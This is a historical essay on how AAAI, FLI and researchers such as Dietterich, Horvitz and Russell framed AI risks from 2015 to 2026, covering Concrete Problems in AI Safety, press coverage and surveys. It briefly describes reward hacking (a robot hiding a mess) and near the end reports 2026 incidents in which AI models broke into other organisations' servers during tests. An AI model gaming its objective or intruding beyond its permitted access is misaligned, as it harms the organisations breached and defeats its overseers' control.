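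FLI partly paid for this work, as Dietterich acknowledged, and so did the NSF. But the robustness agenda seems to have come before the money. In a later talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) placed his 2016 address after Horvitz's 2008 AAAI presidential address, "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World". Six years before Bostrom's book, Horvitz was already talking about machines in environments too complex to model fully. The 2015 list looks like an attempt by two of the agenda's supporters to explain to the public what they already thought was important.

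### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, four months after the address, Dario Amodei posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who were then graduate students. They wanted to turn worries about AI accidents into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on, and they illustrated the problems with a cleaning robot.

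| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest risk in the January 2015 list |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | Sorcerer's Apprentice problem |
| Reward hacking | Hide a mess so that it no longer sees one | Sorcerer's Apprentice problem |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because it can't ask about every object | Sorcerer's Apprentice problem |
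| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Software errors, loosely |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office in a factory, where they are dangerous | Software errors |

Three of the five problems are parts of the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, and separating them is useful because each needs a different remedy. With side effects, the designer forgot to mention the vase. With reward hacking, the designer measured the wrong thing, so the robot can score well without cleaning. With scalable oversight, the designer may know what a good result is but can't check for it often enough. A general penalty for changing the surroundings might protect the vase, but it wouldn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

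Safe exploration fits the 2015 list badly. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The system has to try things to find out what they do, and some mistakes are too serious to make even once. The problem can exist even when the code is perfect and the goal is correct. Distributional shift fits better, since it is essentially what Dietterich was studying with his unfamiliar objects. None of the five problems corresponds to cyberattacks, because the paper is about accidents.

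This overlap isn't good evidence that Dietterich and Horvitz inspired the paper. The links to FLI are much easier to document. Amodei had sat on its review panel, and Christiano and Steinhardt both had FLI grants. Christiano's grant supported his work on the paper, while Steinhardt's $88,050 was for a summer programme for students. The paper also cites the open letter and the research priorities set out by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark.

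The influence did not obviously run the other way either. Dietterich's published address has a long reference list that includes another 2016 paper Steinhardt co-wrote, but not *Concrete Problems*. The two men certainly shared research interests. In June 2016 Steinhardt ran a workshop on reliable machine learning with support from FLI's programme, and Kumar reports Dietterich's impression that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around the workshop's questions. By then the AAAI and FLI circles overlapped so much that it may be impossible to say which of them originated the agenda.

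The similarity also has a simpler explanation. Anyone who builds systems that pursue goals will sooner or later see one achieve its goal in a way nobody wanted, so Dietterich, Russell and Amodei could each have arrived at the problem from their own work. The idea is much older than their research, as the story of the sorcerer's apprentice shows. *Concrete Problems* added a set of tasks that a graduate student could start on without first settling an argument about superintelligence.

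### The conference on AI, ethics and society

The societies themselves hosted another line of research. In February 2018 AAAI and ACM held their first joint Conference on AI, Ethics and Society in New Orleans, alongside AAAI's main meeting. The conference gave academics a regular place to publish and so made the subject count towards a career, which FLI could not easily do with grants.

The programme was much broader than the January 2015 list. One paper presented a method for removing bias from a machine-learning system as it trains. In another, two Cambridge researchers warned against talk of a "race" to develop AI. Its topics of fairness, law and jobs are closer to the USACM statement of 2017 and the socioeconomic risks that Dietterich and Horvitz added in October 2015 than to bugs and cyberattacks.

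The first conference's four chairs included both Huw Price, a founder of CSER, and Francesca Rossi, a former president of IJCAI. Rossi had won an FLI grant in 2015, and said in FLI's announcement that the programme filled a gap in international funding. Vincent Conitzer, who co-chaired the second conference in 2019, also had an FLI grant, for a project on building human moral judgments into AI. FLI's money therefore helped support people who later built up research on AI ethics, but these connections don't show that it caused the conference. AAAI had already held a workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015, before FLI awarded any grants.

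Research on safety and research on ethics nevertheless developed into partly separate fields. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), describes AI safety as a community that formed around effective altruism and the study of existential risk. The community is held together by online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, as well as by research. This account fits much of what happened in 2015, including the friendships that GiveWell disclosed and the grants to people within effective altruism.

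The separation that Ahmed and colleagues describe fits the rest of FLI's list less well. Dietterich was AAAI's president, Manuela Veloso was a past president, and Rossi was president of IJCAI. All three took FLI's money for conventional computer science research. The separation was not there from the start, or at least not among the people FLI funded.

In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that the separation is a mistake and that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They object to reserving the term for possible catastrophes from future systems, because this marginalizes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. By their definition, the 2018 conference was full of safety research, and all five of the risks that Dietterich and Horvitz named in October 2015 belong to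 the field.

Their proposal is attractive because projects would be judged by the harm they might prevent, but a broad definition of the field doesn't help a funder choose between them. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will rank the projects very differently from someone who doesn't, even if they use the same name for the field. The proposal is also about how people ought to use a term, so it can't settle whether the framings of 2015 caused the split.

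### Did government funders respond?

Dietterich and Horvitz had addressed government agencies directly, so public funding is the fairest test of their appeal. The NSF appeared to give them what they wanted when it issued a call for research on "Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems", since they had recommended self-monitoring as a defence against both bugs and cyberattacks.

Yet the only documented influence on that call was Stuart Russell's. Open Philanthropy reports that he had pressed the NSF to include language similar to FLI's own call for proposals. The NSF official in charge had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Dietterich and Horvitz may also have had some influence, since they had signed the letter too and the official could easily have read their October article. But a historian comparing only the NSF's title with that article would probably have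 given them most of the credit, and would have missed Russell.

Open Philanthropy was more tentative about DARPA, which started a programme on AI that can explain its decisions. It thought the programme might be related to the interest that FLI's competition had generated, but said it had no specific information about a connection. The programme has other plausible origins. In 2009, AAAI's panel had already asked for machines that could explain their reasoning, and the military has its own reasons for wanting to know why a system picked a target.

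The clearest trace of Dietterich's thinking is in *AI RFI Response* (Gil 2018), AAAI's reply to a US government request for views on AI research. Yolanda Gil wanted researchers to answer, among other questions, how to make AI robust to "un-modeled aspects of the world", which is almost word for word the fifth item in Dietterich's address. Like him, she then turned to living systems for comparison. The wording is distinctive enough, and Gil and Dietterich close enough, to make direct influence likely. Any such influence was on what AAAI asked for, though, which does not mean the research was funded.

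## How did the press and the public take it, and what has AAAI said since?

Dietterich and Horvitz wanted to change what the public heard about AI as well as what agencies funded. Newspapers and websites reported Horvitz's views in the last week of January 2015, but they drew heavily on a short video and presented him as the man who disagreed with Stephen Hawking.

### A sentence from a video

AAAI had just given Horvitz its Feigenbaum Prize for his research on how machines perceive, reason and make decisions when time is short. In a video about the award, he brought up the concern that people might eventually lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems, and he thought machine intelligence would bring incredible benefits in the end. His confidence seems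 to have depended on people taking precautions.

The headlines left out the precautions. The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence 'will not end human race'* (2015) put the last five words in quotation marks, although they appear in none of Horvitz's remarks in the article. The words echo Hawking's warning to the BBC the month before. City AM's *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence* was even more sweeping. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* contrasted Horvitz with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who had written on Reddit, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Gates expected the danger a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs, so he and Horvitz may have disagreed less about timing than the headline suggests.

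Horvitz had signed FLI's open letter earlier that month. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) named him and Dietterich among the first 70 or so signatories. HuffPost UK and ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* both mentioned the letter but named only Hawking and Musk as signatories, so readers could easily have assumed that Horvitz opposed it. Neither mentioned that he had asked, in his 2014 memo for the hundred-year study, what research would help people understand and reduce the danger from a superintelligence.

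On Microsoft's research blog, Horvitz said he and Dietterich had written the essay to "complement" the public discussion of AI's dangers. He called for vigilance about privacy, hacking, and machines that drive cars or control surgical robots. The Guardian quoted his call for vigilance, and the subheading of The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'* mentioned legal, ethical and psychological issues. The Guardian corrected its article the next day, but only to say that Horvitz ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, not the whole research division.

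The disagreement that journalists reported was real, though. Horvitz doubted that people would lose control of AI, and ITPro quoted a line from the essay that placed doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". In his own blog post, he recommended an article headed "Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances". A hurried reporter could reasonably have concluded that he wanted people to stop worrying.

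Two weeks earlier, the press had exaggerated in the other direction. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which he thought was decades away. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research...* named two people in its headline, neither of them an AI researcher. Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, later described the tone of the letter and its accompanying documents as predominantly upbeat. Within a single month, the press had presented Horvitz both as one of the experts protecting mankind from machines and as the expert who saw no threat, although he had not changed his mind.

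### Thirty years of The New York Times

Horvitz soon helped measure public anxiety himself. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles published since 1986 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph, on five-point scales, for its relevance to AI and its optimism about AI's future. The workers also ticked any hopes or fears the paragraph expressed, from a list that included better healthcare, job losses, military uses and loss of control.

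Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled.

That trend rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Because the data were so sparse, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if even one of the three workers ticked it. They tested this rule on military uses and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two workers to tick it would have removed the mistakes but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

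Mistakes of this kind probably didn't create the trend. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true share of AI articles about loss of control rose from 1% to 4%, and that careless workers added one percentage point in both periods. The measured share would rise from 2% to 5%, so a fourfold increase would look like a 2.5-fold one.

The New York Times is also a poor measure of public opinion, so Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. This is useful support, though the program was trained to detect the kind of language used in the newspaper. They also cited a 2015 poll in which one in three people thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity.

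AAAI may have contributed to the trend. Fast and Horvitz cited the newspaper's 2009 story about the society's own panel at Asilomar as an example of growing fear, and also mentioned it when discussing why coverage rose from late that year. The panel had wanted to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely.

In January 2015 the headlines were mostly about whether to be afraid of AI. The public argument later broadened. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and carried out 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found people arguing about whether engineers design AI's abilities or they emerge as systems grow, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and above all whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

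### Whose warnings did governments hear?

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) is a study of the prestigious people who warned of an existential threat from AI between 2014 and 2018. Galanos called them "expanding experts" because they were undoubtedly experts in other fields but their knowledge of AI was questionable. Galanos traced the effect of their statements on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and argued that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and that governments should include more of them.

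The January 2015 coverage supports part of this. Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz were the first three names on the open letter, but The Independent's headline named Hawking and Musk. When reporters did mention Horvitz, they mainly contrasted him with Hawking.

Plenty of specialists shared the concern, however. Russell had co-written Hawking's article in May 2014. All three founders of DeepMind, then already a leading AI company, and Ilya Sutskever of Google signed the letter that Russell and colleagues launched. The idea itself came from pioneers of computing. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later.

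In a chapter of AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research, Russell and Vincent Conitzer suggested that outsiders became so prominent because the AI winters had taught researchers to avoid speculating about the future. In their view, philosophers such as Bostrom took over that role.

Expertise doesn't guarantee sober judgement either. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, who complained that hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear too much. But many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding.

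### Does superintelligence distract from nearer harms?

Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist, and Shalom Lappin, a linguist, also blamed the media for distorting the open letter. But they thought the fear itself was misplaced. Their argument, in Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), *AI Dangers*, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, runs roughly like this:

1. Predictions of superintelligence extrapolate from the exponential growth of computing power, but AI advances in irregular spurts.
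2. Its recent successes were in narrow tasks and mostly needed huge amounts of data that people had labelled. None of the systems improved themselves.
3. The case for catastrophe therefore rests largely on "mere logical possibility", and many other disasters are logically possible too.
4. To respond sensibly to a danger, people need an estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the technology. Scientists have both for climate change and gene editing, but not for superintelligence.
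5. Automation, by contrast, already threatened jobs, perhaps up to half of those in countries like the United States and Sweden within a few decades, and governments had no plausible plans for the upheaval.

The second step is less convincing now, because today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and can do many kinds of task. The fourth was inconsistent even in 2017, because Dubhashi and Lappin wrote both that AI was too immature for credible risk assessment and that the chance of a singularity in the foreseeable future was "exceedingly small". If nobody could assess the risk credibly, they couldn't know that it was small. A lack of understanding is also a reason to do research, and they did praise *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for grounding such worries in real machine learning.

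Dubhashi and Lappin contrasted the two dangers but did not quite say that one draws attention away from the other. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2016) argued that worrying about very smart machines "distracts us" from the real threat of machines that are too dumb, which can harm individuals but not humanity. Criticism of this kind has continued, and *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) names Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, among the scholars who criticise talk of existential risk in the popular media.

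But people can worry about immediate and future harms at the same time, as Horvitz and the campaigners against autonomous weapons did. Conitzer and Russell pointed out that people concerned with immediate harms and people concerned with future ones had long worked together on autonomous weapons, and they called the division between them an "artificial schism".

Fast and Horvitz's figures are some evidence for this reply. As fear of losing control grew, the share of AI articles expressing worry about jobs also rose sharply, as did the share expressing ethical concerns. Those shares should have fallen if newspapers had room for only a fixed amount of worry. But one article can express several fears, and some of the ethical concerns came from the same warnings by Hawking and Musk. The figures also can't show how much more attention jobs would have received if Hawking had said nothing.

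Money and researchers' time are scarcer than space in the press. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 58% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety said research on AI ethics lacked resources. The shortage is real, but the survey doesn't show that attention to superintelligence caused it.

Some critics suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem important and to draw attention away from harm they are already causing. Conitzer and Russell doubted that a company benefits from telling people its technology might end humanity. They added that immediate harms deserve attention either way.

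### The presidents' letter of 2023

In March 2023, after ChatGPT had revived public worry about AI, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI research. Its signatories included Russell, Bengio, Musk and Selman, by then a former AAAI president. That spring, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

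*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which quotes the statement, reports that people's median prediction was two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five until superintelligence. In the survey of AI researchers that October, the combined forecast for human-level AI was 2047.

Between these two statements, in April, nineteen past, present and incoming AAAI presidents, including Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, signed a much milder letter. In the letter, which is on AAAI's website, they offered "a balanced perspective" and began with AI's benefits, from cancer screening to sorting the post. They then listed its dangers: errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors", and effects on jobs. They did not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause.

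They asked governments to regulate applications of AI "insightfully", prevent criminal uses and give scientists enough resources to study large models. They asked companies to let university researchers use their models and to share information about safety and fairness. They also encouraged AAAI to do more on safety, ethics and AI's longer-term effects.

The presidents signed as individuals, so their letter, like the 2015 statement, was not official AAAI policy. But nineteen presidents signed it, going back to 1980, so it is a better guide to the views of the society's leaders than a statement by two of them. Selman signed both this letter and the call for a pause, which shows that a person could support both a pause and the presidents' programme. The letter doesn't mention extinction, but this doesn't show that the signatories thought extinction impossible, because a letter that so many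 people must agree on will probably omit whatever divides them.

### The report of 2025

Francesca Rossi, then finishing her term as AAAI's president, selected 24 experienced researchers for a new presidential panel. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online, and covered 17 topics. Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman took part again, and so did Etzioni and Russell, who had argued in 2016 over what AAAI's fellows believed. The findings are the panel members' own opinions, but AAAI published them and surveyed its community on every topic.

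In the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, Conitzer and Russell went much further than the society's leaders had in 2015, when they called the danger "very small and far in the future". They called the difficulty of specifying objectives correctly the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. They wrote that this difficulty makes AI systems very likely to end up with objectives that differ from ours, and that people might be unable to stop them. This is essentially Bostrom's argument.

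They attributed this line of thinking to a community outside mainstream academic AI but clearly took it seriously. They wrote that some once-futuristic ideas were no longer futuristic, that current methods of aligning AI with human wishes were "extremely brittle", and that nobody had adequate technical or regulatory means of dealing with the risks. One of their open questions was what the early signs of AI systems escaping human control might be.

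The chapter is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks, because Russell had held these views since at least 2014. AAAI's request that he write the chapter was new.

The results of AAAI's survey were more mixed. Of its 475 respondents, about two thirds were in universities and a fifth were students, and they chose which topics to answer questions on. The exact percentages suggest that only about 160 people answered the part on ethics and safety. Their most pressing ethical concerns were misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%). But 56% wanted better coordination between people who study short-term ethical problems and those who study long-term dangers.

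| Concern | Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | Presidents' letter, 2023 | AAAI report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors | First on the list | Named | Chapters on factual accuracy and on testing |
| Cyberattacks | On the list | "Bad actors" and criminal uses | AI-driven crime, and attacks on AI systems |
| Sorcerer's Apprentice problem | On the list | Not named | Central to the argument about control |
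| Jobs and inequality | Added in October | Jobs named | Possible mass unemployment |
| Bias and privacy | Not on the list | Both named | Both discussed |
| Loss of control | Discussed separately, as a remote risk | Not named | A serious danger, in the chapter by Conitzer and Russell |

The near-term risks that Dietterich and Horvitz described have therefore held up well, and so has their demand for better testing. Three quarters of those who answered the survey's questions on evaluation thought that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. Dietterich and Horvitz's low estimate of the risk of losing control has held up less well. They treated the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem as urgent and loss of control as remote, whereas Conitzer and Russell treated the two as a single problem that gets worse as machines become more capable.

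### The headlines of 2025

The press mostly ignored this chapter and reported the one on AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Respondents also preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, by 77% to 23%. The second question seems fairly easy to answer, since few people would favor an unacceptable balance. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that most respondents nevertheless did not want to halt the pursuit of AGI.

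As in 2015, headlines made a limited answer sound broader. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* described "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, though the panel had 24 members and the hundreds had answered a survey. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* was closer to what the survey had asked. It also quoted Russell, who thought that investing so heavily in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand the results, had always been "misplaced". Russell was worried about AGI, partly because companies did not understand what they were building. Someone who read only that AI companies were on the wrong path might have concluded instead that there was little to fear from it.

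### AAAI and AI since March 2025

It is too early to say whether the 76% were right, partly because AI companies have changed their methods as well as adding computing power. Another result from the same survey already looks doubtful. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. The AI model that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 found the argument on its own, though a symbolic program, Lean, checked the proof.

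Conitzer and Russell's question about early warning signs soon became practical. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Meta described a similar case in August. People had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so the incidents don't show how the models would behave in normal use. But each incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, which the lists of 2015 had treated as separate dangers.

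In 2015 reporters could contrast worried outsiders with a calm expert from the industry. By 2026 the people giving warnings included Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company. On 12 September 2026 he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

FLI's side of the debate still includes both specialists and celebrities. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement on how to do it safely. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Prince Harry and Russell among the signatories. Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

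AAAI does not appear to have issued a formal statement on AI risk in 2026, and has held discussions instead. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a video in which Horvitz and Russell discuss AGI with Holger Hoos, another panel member. In January, *AAAI presidential panel AI perception versus reality video discussion* (Smith, 2026) introduced a second video, in which Dietterich and three other researchers discuss the gap between what AI can do and what people think it can do. Later that month, according to AAAI's conference programme, Horvitz and Selman joined two other former presidents for a session on the future of AI. The society's next president will be Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, who signed FLI's open letter in 2015.
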